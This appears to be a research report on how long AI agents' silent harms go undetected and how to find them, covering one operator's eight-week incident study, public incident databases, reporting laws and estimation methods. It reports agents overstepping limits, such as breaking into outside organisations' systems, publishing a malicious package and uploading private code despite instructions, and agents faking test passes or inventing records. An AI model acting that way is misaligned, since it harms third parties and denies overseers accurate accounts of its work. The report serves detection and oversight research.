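There is a good case for grading hidden harms as more severe, because many harms grow with time. If the wrong discounts cost the wholesaler $100 a day from the first invoice, the loss is $200 after two days and $8,700 after 87. A grade based on the first day's loss would be far too low.

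But if the grade already reflects a loss of $8,700, multiplying it by a high detection rating counts the delay twice. Combining severity and hiddenness also makes it hard to tell a trivial error that nobody will ever find from a serious one that somebody will find tomorrow. Severity and hiddenness need different responses, since better monitoring would shorten the delay but wouldn't make deleting a database less damaging.

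It is therefore better to record how hidden a harm is separately from how severe it is, and to grade severity by how long the harm is likely to last. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, keeps hiddenness and severity separate when classifying AI failures. Severity runs from low to critical, and another scale records how many people the failure affects. Detectability is immediate, delayed or silent. A failure is silent if someone finds it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. The silent category combines how someone found the failure with how long it took, so a failure revealed by a complaint within an hour doesn't fit. Recording the hours to detection, as Bajaj also does, avoids this problem.

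Tests of agents could use the same approach. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats every violation as equally disqualifying, and suggest weighting violations by risk. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) proposes a compliance score that weights each broken rule by severity. A test could also report which of its checks caught each violation, so a company could see which harms it would miss by checking only the final state.

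## How long have agents' silent harms lasted, and who found them?

Wu provides the fullest direct measurement of agents' silent failures. Wu's personal-assistant system had 22 in eight weeks, which stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the system's output noticed about 70% of them, while thousands of automated checks showed nothing wrong.

At other organisations, known detection delays range from about an hour to as long as eight months. When agents entered an outside organisation's systems, the victim was seldom the first to find the problem.

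### One system over eight weeks

Wu's system answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord and sends its owner regular digests based on about 1,100 stored notes. It has run on a single Mac since early March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs.

The study covers incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that met three conditions. The failure had to reach the live system, every automated indicator had to look healthy for some period during the failure, and Wu had to have finished a full written analysis of its causes. The study excluded obvious crashes, so it can't show what share of the system's failures were silent.

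Wu grouped the incidents by how the error escaped notice, not by which program failed.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the one used for development | 1 | A messaging app split long messages at an undocumented limit |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption about the live system | 4 | A component ran without its filter for five days |
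| A program dropped the error or removed its cause | 5 | A digest failed with only the words "Bad Gateway" |
| The system turned an error into believable false content | 4 | A digest reported a "platform crisis" that hadn't happened |
| Someone skipped a step in setting up a job, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days |

Wu classified the incidents with only Anthropic's Claude, which also helped build the system's defences, co-wrote the incident analyses and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu acknowledges that others might classify two or three of the incidents as not silent. The analyses are public, however, so an outsider could repeat the classification.

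### From a bad character to a "platform crisis"

Every night, one of the system's jobs looked for common themes in about 290 notes. It asked a model to pick out themes from the notes, saved the answers, and then asked a model to combine them into a report. Wu traced how one malformed character in a note turned into a false news story:

1. The character caused an error while the program was writing a request to the model, so the request went out incomplete.
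2. The program that received the request rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job printed that message to the same output channel as its results. The next step treated everything in the channel as results, so it saved a list of error messages as if they were themes from the notes.
4. The model that wrote the report received the error messages and produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
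5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu calls this a "fail-plausible" failure, in which a system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. Unlike a gray failure, which only hides the problem, a fail-plausible one also gives the user false evidence that the system is working, such as a fluent report that arrives on time. The user would have had to know something about the state of Hugging Face to doubt this report.

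The other three fail-plausible incidents began differently. In one, an old system alert remained in the chat history, and the model answered an unrelated question by telling the user to change a security setting on the Mac. In another, a digest announced the public release of a software version that existed only in the project's internal notes. In the third, a call to the model failed, and a fallback routine presented leftover headings as a weekly review and falsely recorded that the model had written it. The review looked good enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

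Wu argues that the models in these incidents behaved as trained and that the fault lay in the text they received. The most important fix to the theme-finding job was adding ">&2", which sent log messages to a separate channel. Wu also added warnings against invention to the prompts but treats them as a last resort. Wu's system ran mainly on Qwen3-235B. A stronger model might have recognised that the text was a list of error messages, so this mistake may be less common in systems that use newer models.

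### A backup that failed for 60 days

In the longest incident in Wu's study, a backup to an external drive kept failing with a permission error. Over several weeks, the investigation ruled out six explanations, including the drive's format, the ownership of the files and a loose connection. The cause was in the operating system's log. By default, macOS denies full disk access to programs that its scheduler starts, including the backup.

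The same restriction had blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate. One of them lists the files that programs have open. When macOS refused it access, it returned an empty list, which is also what it returns when no files are open. The investigation recorded the empty results as normal. Wu has since changed the tools to record refusals separately.

This failure is evidence about the software around an agent. No model decision caused it, and it could have happened to any scheduled program on a Mac. It still matters because people rely on that software to find out what the agent did.

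The 60 days also overstate the time to detection, perhaps greatly. Somebody must have known that the backup was failing during the weeks spent ruling out explanations, and elsewhere in the paper Wu calls the episode a 60-day investigation. This case seems to have been unusual, since in Wu's experience a silent failure takes 10 to 100 times as long to detect as to repair.

Two other figures don't fit the stated range. Wu describes a nine-hour outage, which is shorter than the 13-hour minimum, and a group of 67 checks that ran no code "for months", which is probably longer than the maximum. Wu may have counted these as parts of larger incidents. Either way, the range is best read as less than a day to about two months.

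### Who noticed the failures

If the 70% refers to incidents, a person reading the output noticed about 15 of the 22. The clues were often small, such as a digest that looked shallow, a message that arrived in an unexpected number of parts, or an analysis that didn't arrive. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 checks on its configuration and behaviour showed no problem during most of the incidents.

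The study excluded failures that tests caught before they reached the live system, so the tests' share of discoveries was bound to be close to zero, as Wu acknowledges. The low share therefore doesn't show that the tests were useless. The more informative result is that a person using the product found most of the failures that got past the tests.

The 70% figure is rough, and Wu gives no percentages for the other ways of finding failures. The figure probably also depends on who was reading the output. Wu built the system, knew what each message should look like, and set aside 30 minutes a week to examine the output without writing any code. An ordinary customer would have less idea of what was missing, and an agent that updates a database overnight may produce nothing that anyone reads.

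Wu also had a model review the previous day's output. It found some real faults, including a fabrication and two errors in its own program. But it once saw only a sample of a complete text and wrongly reported that the text was cut short. An AI reviewer can help, but someone has to check its reports.

### Why some failures lasted longer than others

Wu found that how long a fault went undetected depended on how far it was from anyone or anything that might observe it, not on how complex the code was. A test or the next run quickly exposed ordinary coding errors. Failures involving operating system permissions, program installation, or the monitoring itself lasted longer.

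A new daily job passed all its tests but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule. Since it never started, it logged no error. In another case, a monitoring script crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring the script itself. During the nine-hour outage, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours setting silenced both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A second program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a third restarted the service and reported success without checking that it worked.

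The shortest and longest incidents in Wu's range both belong to the group of skipped steps and blocked tools, so knowing the group wouldn't have helped anyone predict the delay. In the 13-hour incident, an agent wrote notes into a control file and the user stopped getting replies. Neither that fault nor the backup failure involved complicated code, but a user waiting for a reply is likely to notice when none comes, while few people check a backup until they need it.

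This supports Wu's explanation, but it is hard to test because Wu doesn't measure distance separately from delay. If a fault counts as distant because nobody noticed it for weeks, the explanation is true by definition. A fairer test would rate each part of a system in advance, perhaps by the number of steps between it and something a person regularly reads, and then check whether failures in the distant parts last longer.

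The study also couldn't have recorded a delay longer than about three months, because the system had been running for only that long when Wu stopped collecting data on 11 June 2026. Any failure still undetected on that date is missing from the data.

### Could the existing checks have caught them?

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place before each one could have caught it. Those checks could not have fully caught any of the incidents, but they could have given a partial warning in two cases. In 12 of the 15, the cause was of a kind that no check addressed. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent the same kind of failure from recurring in 13 of the 15.

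The zero is weak evidence against the automated checks, because an incident entered the study only if the automated indicators had stayed healthy. The audit therefore could not count failures that the checks prevented. The 13 is a judgement by the people who built the new checks, but the study has some evidence to support it. Wu repaired a missing line in one program, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. When Wu instead turned a lesson into an automatic search of the whole codebase, that kind of failure had not recurred by 11 June, after at most a few months of observation.

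Operators can therefore expect automated checks to be much better at preventing known failures from recurring than at revealing new kinds. To catch new kinds of failure, Wu's system depended mainly on someone noticing that the output looked wrong.

### Delays across the known cases

Few other organisations have published when a silent harm began and when it ended. The table compares three of Wu's incidents, including the shortest and the longest, with cases from elsewhere, two of which have almost no dates. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) covers the intrusions that CERT-In reported, in which agents used credentials exposed in places such as public code and configuration files. OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026) concerns a coding tool that copied users'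 private code to cloud storage, even when they had told it not to open certain files.

| Harm | Onset | Detection | Delay | Finder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule breach: a Claude model publishes a malicious package | April–July 2026 | About an hour later | About 1 hour | PyPI's automated security systems | Anthropic |
| Corrupted control file: an assistant stops replying | Unknown | Unknown | 13 hours | Unknown, probably the user | Wu |
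| Rule breach: OpenAI's agents reach the internet | 26 May 2026 | Late May 2026 | 5 days at most | OpenAI staff | OpenAI |
| Rule breach: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | 5 days at most | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Software fault: a component runs without its filter | Unknown | Unknown | 5 days | Unknown | Wu |
| Software fault: a backup fails | Unknown | Unknown | 60 days, including diagnosis | Unknown | Wu |
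| Leak: agents publish a software company's screenshots | Early July 2026 | Probably 9 September 2026 or later | At least nine weeks | Glow | Glow |
| Rule breach: earliest of the three break-ins Anthropic found in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 85–114 days | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Rule breach: an early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's machine | January 2026 | August 2026 | 182–242 days | Anthropic | Anthropic |
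| Rule breach: an OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal | 18 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI | TechSpot |
| Leak: Copilot summarises confidential emails | Unknown | 21 January 2026 | Unknown | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Leak: Grok Build uploads private code | Unknown | By 13 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | OECD |
| Rule breach: agents read Indian organisations' records | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | AI companies | The New Indian Express |

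The short delays mostly occurred where somebody or something was already watching. PyPI scans uploaded packages, Hugging Face monitors its own servers, and a user who sends a message expects a reply. The longest delays ended only when someone searched for problems, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. This pattern comes from very different systems and agrees with Wu's explanation.

In five of the rows, agents entered an outside organisation's systems. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have found the intrusion first, and in the other four cases the developer found it. The share of victims who notice may be higher than this, because these cases are public mostly because developers disclosed them.

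Many of the dates also come from the company whose agent did the damage, and outsiders have confirmed few of them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident without payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Redwood didn't set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

This table can't establish a typical delay, because the median depends heavily on which incidents are included. The nine rows with a figure have a median of five days. The two shortest could arguably be left out, because PyPI removed a malicious package without anyone recognising that an AI company's test had gone wrong, and the user whose assistant stopped replying would almost certainly have noticed. Without those two rows, the median is 60 days, a figure that includes weeks of diagnosis. Adding the rest of Wu's incidents, most of which lasted hours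 or days, would probably lower it again.

The cases missing from the table matter even more, because the harms that last longest are the least likely to have reached it so far. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that runs language models, attributes the shortage of silent failures in bug trackers and incident reports to most organisations having no means of noticing them. It adds that engineers fix loud failures because monitoring catches them. The earliest known onset in the table is January 2026, so no case with a known start could yet have stayed hidden for a year.

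## What do incident records miss, and can the gap be estimated?

Public records of AI incidents probably leave out most silent harms. They include a harm only after somebody has noticed it, traced it to an agent and made it public, which happens far more easily with a deleted database than with a wrong figure. Laws that require companies to report incidents don't close the gap, because their deadlines start only when a company knows something has happened.

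Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases a search has missed by correcting for harms that nobody has found yet, comparing two independent searches, or planting known faults and counting how many of them people find. Today's public records of harms caused by agents lack the information these methods need.

### Four steps into a public record

For the wholesaler's shifted discounts to appear in a public database, somebody has to notice the error, as the analyst did on 9 June, and trace it to the agent. The clerk who corrected one invoice in May took the error for a typing mistake, and if the analyst had thought the same, the case would have ended there. The wholesaler also has to disclose the error publicly, and the people who run the database have to find the story and decide that it meets their rules.

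The losses at each step multiply, so two equally common harms can leave very different records. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate this.

| Step | Deleted databases | Shifted discounts |
|---|---|---|
| The harm occurs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Somebody notices it | 950 (95%) | 300 (30%) |
| Somebody traces it to an agent | 760 (80%) | 120 (40%) |
| The company makes it public | 76 (10%) | 6 (5%) |
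| A database collects it | 38 (50%) | 3 (50%) |

A reader of this database would conclude that agents delete databases about 13 times as often as they shift discounts.

Surveys give a rough idea of where real cases go missing from incident records. The security company Zenity commissioned one from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body. In it, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and detection and response took hours or days. Respondents could describe only incidents they had found, so those times exclude any harm that was still undetected.

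Tracing can fail because nobody knows the agent exists. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, with the security company Token Security, 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about. Even when investigators know which system to examine, they may be unable to establish what it did. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and extent is unavoidable.

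Most companies that do trace a harm to an agent probably keep it to themselves. In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one agent-related incident in a year. But the AI Incident Database, a public archive built mainly from news coverage, added only 109 incidents of all kinds between February and April 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) classed seven of them as workflow failures by agents or similar software. A disclosure rate can't be estimated from the survey, because its sponsor sells products for controlling agents and respondents may have counted minor events. Still, the difference is consistent with Halamish and Tokarev's account that practitioners had mostly discussed such failures "behind closed doors".

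None of the seven was a silent harm. In four, an agent deleted something: a course provider's infrastructure, the contents of a user's D: drive, 15 years of family photos, and the PocketOS database. Another was a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. In the sixth, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer, and in the seventh, an agent completed a task that a project had set aside for a newcomer.

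The last step depends on the database's rules and on where its editors look. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask editors to identify a specific event, somebody or something it harmed, and an AI system without which the harm probably wouldn't have happened in the same way. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, and classify a harm that nobody has detected yet as an "issue" instead. They also warn that the database probably overrepresents spectacular events, prominent companies and English-language news, and may underrepresent harms inside private organisations or in ordinary administration, which would include an agent's mistake in a price list.

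A deliberate search can change the incident record considerably. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July lists 148 new incidents, at least 15 of them from Kosovo. An editor had noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local press. The increase came from that search, and Atherton cautions against using it to measure how often harms occurred in Kosovo. A similar search is unlikely to find silent corruption, because the press usually doesn't report it.

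### Deletions and hidden corruption in Cyera's analysis

The clearest example of how this affects statistics about agents is the analysis that Halamish and Tokarev published in May 2026 for Cyera, which sells data-security software. They started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press, practitioners' accounts and other sources. They verified 344 as relevant to businesses, and in 188 of those, an AI system did the damage with no attacker involved.

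The largest category was real-world damage, which they divided into four types. Their text and their chart give different numbers.

| Type of damage | Cases in the text | Cases in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disruption of a service or physical system | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

Hidden corruption includes invented records, false test passes that conceal broken code, and silent reversals of people's work. It makes up 17% of the damage according to the text, but 21% according to the chart. The main categories also add up to 218 cases (137 of damage, 59 of agents exceeding their access, and 22 of exposed data), 30 more than the stated total of 188. Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference.

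They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. They don't report how often the reviewers disagreed with the model, which would be useful to know, particularly for a category as loosely defined as hidden corruption. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models' classifications with those of expert reviewers.

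Sorting the incidents perfectly would not remove the bias in the reports. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours incidents "public and dramatic enough to be reported". Suppose one in 10 deletions reached the public record, but only one in 100 cases of hidden corruption did. The 65 deletions would then represent 650, and the 23 hidden cases 2,300. These rates are invented, and the real ones could be closer together or further apart. The counts are therefore not enough to determine whether agents more often delete data or corrupt it.

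The bias also affects Halamish and Tokarev's advice. They recommend five controls, ranked by how often their absence shows up in the data. Approval for irreversible actions comes first because deletions dominate the cases. Logging every action comes last, even though they write that corruption stays hidden mainly because this logging is missing. A company that adopted only the first few controls would be well protected against the harms that were already easiest to see.

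Trends over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The analysis found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which Halamish and Tokarev attribute to companies letting agents act unattended. That is plausible, but public interest in agents was also growing. TIME similarly attributes part of the rise in incidents in the AI Incident Database to more media attention. Halamish and Tokarev expect agents' failures to shift from obvious deletion towards hidden corruption. If they are right, public counts could fall while the damage increases.

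### Databases that store one date

Calculating time to detection requires the dates of onset and detection, but the main public databases are designed to store only one date per incident.

The AI Incident Database gives each incident a single date. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the day of the harmful event or, for a continuing harm, the day it first occurred. If editors can't establish either, they may use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of their main source. Editors can explain a gap between dates in an optional note, but the database has no field for the date of discovery.

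The fallback dates cause the most trouble for silent harms, because their start is hardest to establish. If the wholesaler's agent had left no record of its edit, an editor might date the incident to the first news report. The measured delay between the incident and that report would then be zero days, although the real delay was 98.

When the database's incident date is a true onset, the time from that date to the first attached news report gives an upper limit on the time to detection, since publication normally comes after detection. The limit can be very loose because it includes however long the company took to go public.

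The date an incident entered the database is even less useful. Police in Maryland arrested a woman in June 2021 after allegedly relying on a facial-recognition match. She knew about the arrest immediately, but it was not added to the database until between May and July 2026, about five years later.

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger, more automated monitor. The OECD says it had about 18,900 entries in November 2026, each with one date. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software groups news articles about the same event and language models determine whether the event is an incident. Another model then uses three of the articles to write the summary and fill in details such as severity.

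The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. This works reasonably well for a crash or an outage. But suppose a company announces on 1 October that an agent has corrupted its records, then discovers three weeks later that the damage began in March. Articles reporting the March start date would probably create a second incident, and the first would keep its original date. The monitor would then have two entries for one harm, and neither would show how long the harm went undetected.

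A proposed international standard has the same gap. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items for an incident report, seven of them mandatory. The only date is the "date of first known occurrence", which is optional. The form has fields for the submitter's relation to the incident, such as user or developer, but not for who first noticed the harm or when. Adding those two fields would let researchers tabulate detection delays from ordinary reports, although submitters would often have to estimate when the harm began.

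### Reporting deadlines that start with awareness

Legal duties to report could in principle bring in incidents that nobody reports voluntarily. But three rules that might apply to agents all count the reporting deadline from when somebody becomes aware of a problem.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 33 | 72 hours, where feasible | The organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach | In force since 2018 |
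| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, or less in graver cases | The provider or deployer becomes aware of a serious incident | Applies from August 2026, but most high-risk rules come later |
| CERT-In's 2022 directions | 6 hours | The organisation notices an incident or somebody tells it about one | In force since 2022 |

The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental alteration of personal data, so it can cover an agent corrupting customer records as well as leaking them. However, the breach must involve a failure of security, and an organisation needn't notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

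Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report most serious incidents within 15 days, deaths within 10 days, and widespread infringements or serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within 2 days. Providers must report sooner if they establish a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident. The article applies only to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring.

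Article 73's present effect is unclear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, but the sections that classify and regulate systems such as those used in hiring don't apply until 2 December 2027. Article 73 isn't in those sections, so its deadlines have formally begun to apply. But it is hard to see how a provider could owe a report on a high-risk system before the rules that define such systems take effect.

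No deadline would have helped with the Indian intrusions described earlier. The organisations hadn't detected the agents' access, so their six hours hadn't started.

It makes sense to start the reporting deadline when a company becomes aware of an incident, since nobody can report what they don't know. But this gives companies a reason not to search their agents' transcripts, because they may find incidents that they then have to report within days, and they have no such duty if they never look. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early among the aims of Article 73. The rule can help other users of the same system, who may recognise a problem after reading about it, but somebody has to find the first case without that help.

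Another part of the Act comes closer to requiring a search, because providers of the most capable general-purpose models must keep track of serious incidents as well as report them. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants providers to track and document signs of an incident continuously, because these are often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider becomes aware of the incident.

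### Why recorded delays look too short

Even if a database recorded when every known harm occurred and when it was discovered, right truncation would make its average detection delay too short, because harms not yet discovered would be missing. The size of this error is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Assume that agents' harms start at a steady rate over a period of *T* days, and that researchers gather the data on the last day. Assume also that the chance of somebody finding a given harm is the same every day, which makes the delays exponentially distributed, and that the true average delay is *m* days. A harm that starts on day *s* has *T* − *s* days in which to come to light. The chance that it does is 1 − e^(−(*T* − *s*)/*m*). Averaging this over all starting days gives the share of harms found by the end:

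*F* = 1 − (*m*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

If the period is 180 days and the true average delay is 200 days, e^(−0.9) is about 0.407 and *F* = 1 − 1.111 × 0.593 = 0.34, so the database contains only 34% of the harms.

Those 34% are mostly the quick discoveries. A delay of ten days can appear in the data if the harm started at any time in the first 170 days, but a delay of 170 days can appear only if the harm started in the first ten. Taking this into account, the average recorded delay is

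*A* = (*m*/*F*)[1 + e^(−*T*/*m*) − (2*m*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))]

which comes to about 52 days. The researchers would report that people find agents' harms in under two months, when the true average is more than six.

The recorded average also hardly changes when the true one does.

| True average delay (days) | Share of harms found by day 180 | Average recorded delay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73% | 33 |
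| 200 | 34% | 52 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 58 |

The recorded average in this model can't exceed 60 days, a third of the period, however long the true delay is. A few dozen cases are too few to reliably distinguish an average of 52 days from one of 58, so the same data would fit a true average of six months or nearly three years. Wu's figures have this limitation too.

The simplest remedy is to wait. If the researchers went back a year later and counted only the harms that started in the original 180 days, they would find 89% of them under the same assumptions. They could also correct the figures sooner with a statistical model that accounts for how much time there was to discover each harm. Both approaches need a reliable onset date for every case, and the correction also needs the date of discovery and the date the search ended. A database that sometimes substitutes the date of a news report doesn't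 have reliable dates for every case.

Neither approach can reveal harms that nobody will ever find. If half of all wrong figures sat in files that no one ever checked, the delays recorded for the other half would be the same as if the unchecked half did not exist. Estimating how many errors are never found requires a different kind of evidence.

### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, also works for estimating the number of errors. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and fish again. If few of the second catch have marks, there are probably many more fish than anyone has caught.

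Suppose two people independently review the same agent's work. The first finds 20 harms and the second finds 15, of which six are on both lists. The second reviewer has found six of the first reviewer's 20, or 30%. If that reviewer finds 30% of all harms, then 15 harms are 30% of the total, and the total is 50. In general,

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂)/*b*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and *b* is the number that both found. The two reviewers have found 29 different harms between them, so about 21 remain.

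The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. It would be 75 if the reviewers had four cases in common and about 38 if they had eight.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes every harm is equally easy to find. Suppose the agent has caused 130 harms, of which 30 are easy to find and 100 are hard. Each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each easy one and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 20 harms, 15 easy and 5 hard. About eight of these are found by both reviewers, nearly all of them easy, so the formula estimates a total of about 52. This is about 78 too low because the large overlap among the easy harms makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

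If neither reviewer can find the hard cases, the formula's estimate excludes them. Two people who read only transcripts could precisely estimate the number of harms visible in transcripts, but their estimate would not cover a file that the harness damaged without recording the damage.

The formula may underestimate how many faults Meta's two tools for finding faulty processors miss, because both tools run test programs and may miss the same faults. Of the faults that at least one tool could detect, Fleetscanner could find 93% and Ripple 77%, and both could find 70%. For every 100 detected faults, the formula gives a total of 102 (93 × 77 ÷ 70), which implies that the tools missed only two. At Google, tests found fewer than half of the defective machines, which is a good reason to doubt such a low estimate.

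The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer reads only file changes and the other reads only network records, they may find very few of the same cases because they are looking for different things, and a small overlap raises the estimate.

Public databases are a poor source of two lists for this estimate. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on news coverage, so they miss the same unreported harms, and the estimate would tend to be too low. The monitor may also split one harm into several entries, which would raise the estimate. Cyera's collection can't be compared with either database for this purpose, because Cyera drew its cases partly from both.

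A company with complete transcripts could estimate the gap much better. It would need two teams to review the same runs without seeing each other's results, ideally using different types of evidence, each of which could reveal every kind of harm. It would also need a consistent way to decide when two findings were the same harm. Anthropic's repeated scans don't meet these conditions, because the company designed the later scans knowing what it had already found.

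### Planting known faults

Researchers can also measure directly how thorough a search is by planting faults in the material and counting how many the searchers find. Software testers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s.

Suppose the wholesaler plants 40 wrong figures in its records and tells none of the staff who normally check them. Over three months, the staff find ten of the planted errors, or 25%, and 12 real ones. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, there were about 48 real errors (12 ÷ 0.25), and 36 of them are still there. The formula is

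*N* ≈ *n* × *S*/*s*

where *n* is the number of real errors found, *S* is the number of faults planted and *s* is the number of those that the staff found.

Seeding is especially useful for measuring delays because the wholesaler knows when it planted each fault and which ones nobody has found. After three months it can report that 75% of the planted faults are still hidden, whereas an incident database would contain only the faults found quickly.

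The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted faults resemble the real ones. If the wholesaler plants missing rows while its agent mostly alters amounts, the staff may find half of the planted faults but only a quarter of the real ones. The estimate would be 24 real errors when there are actually 48. Planting copies of mistakes that people have already discovered doesn't solve this, because the copies would leave out the kinds of mistakes that people haven't been able to find.

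Tests such as DELEGATE-52 are a better source of errors to plant, because they measure damage whether or not a reader would notice it. A company could run its own agent on copies of its documents, collect the agent's errors and plant a random sample of them.

Planting faults safely is harder, because a wrong discount in the live price list could reach a customer. The wholesaler might put the faults only in copies or remove them before anyone sends an invoice. But that would exclude customers, who may be the most likely to notice, and so could make detection look worse than it is. Staff who know about the experiment may also check more carefully than usual, which would make detection look better.

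The incident databases have no place to record the results of such experiments. An entry describes a harm that somebody found, but not how likely the organisation was to find it. If one company reports three cases of silent corruption and another reports none, the second may have better agents, or it may have no one checking their work. A detection rate from planted faults would help distinguish these explanations.

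## What finds silent harms sooner?

A company can find corrupted records sooner by comparing them with a source that the agent didn't write. It can detect stolen credentials by planting fake ones and watching for their use. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos put fake credentials and unique web links into about two million prompts. It found intruders at three AI providers, none of which had noticed them.

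Rule breaches are harder to find because harmful runs are so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. All of these methods also depend on working alarms and on logs that still exist when someone needs them.

### Checking records for corruption

The wholesaler could have looked for its shifted discounts in several ways.

| Check | Would it have found the shift? | What it could miss |
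|---|---|---|
| Compare each discount with the one the sales manager approved | Yes | A wrong discount that the manager approved |
| Test a rule, such as "no product sells below cost" | Only if a shifted discount broke the rule | A wrong discount that still leaves a profit |
| Compare the new list with the old one, product by product | Yes | An error that was already in the old list |
| Ask a salesperson to read the list | Perhaps | Any wrong discount that looks normal |

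The first check is reconciliation, which means comparing a record with a separate record of the same facts, as bookkeepers do with their ledger and a bank statement. It works because the bank keeps its own record. If the agent had prepared both lists of discounts, they could match and both be wrong.

A test can lack this independence without anyone realising. In one of Wu's incidents, 12 tests passed while the live system was sending messages in three parts instead of four. The tests used sample text with a heading style that the live program never produced.

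Reconciliation can also reveal that something hasn't happened, even when the omission may have left no log entry. Wu discovered a daily job that had never run because nobody had scheduled it, then built a program that compares the jobs that should exist with the computer's actual schedule. The program could also correct the schedule, and a bug made it add duplicate entries three times. Wu now requires audits to report differences without changing anything.

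Rules that must always hold, such as the one Dip and colleagues used to catch wrong counts, are useful when there is no second record to compare against. A check of this kind produced the wholesaler's unread warning about odd profit margins. Sending that warning to a person might have avoided most of the 81-day delay before the analyst found the error.

Comparing versions of a file is easy when an agent has changed three lines out of 500. If the agent has reformatted the whole file, every line may differ, and a program has to match up the values instead. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each of their 52 kinds of document, so a company would probably write such programs only for its most important files.

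People reading the output noticed most of Wu's silent failures, but a reader can easily miss a wrong figure that looks normal. Checking a random sample of entries against their sources is more reliable. If 2% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 100 will include at least one error about 87% of the time, and a sample of 10 about 18% of the time. A shifted column is much easier to catch this way, because most of its entries are wrong.

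### Canaries and the Dragos study

A leak needn't change any record, so comparing records may not reveal it. A fake key planted as a canary can reveal a leak, because its owner gets an alert when anyone tries to use it. False alarms should be rare, since nobody has an ordinary reason to try the key.

Canary credentials can also raise an alert quickly. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the blogger hrbrmstr describes an intruder who stole 53 of them from decoy computers over six days and tried to use each one within ten seconds of stealing it. The software company Grafana Labs reports in *Canary tokens* (2025) that canaries led it to an intruder's trail after a security incident that April.

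*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports Dragos's much larger study, which sent the seeded prompts to widely used AI services. The planted credentials included working AWS keys for empty accounts. Anyone who used a key gained nothing of value but revealed that somebody had read the prompt.

The three providers where Dragos found intruders run AI models for other companies. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest breach began in mid-July, and the providers learned of the thefts only when the researchers told them. In the largest breach, an attacker stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the attacker tested some of them within hours.

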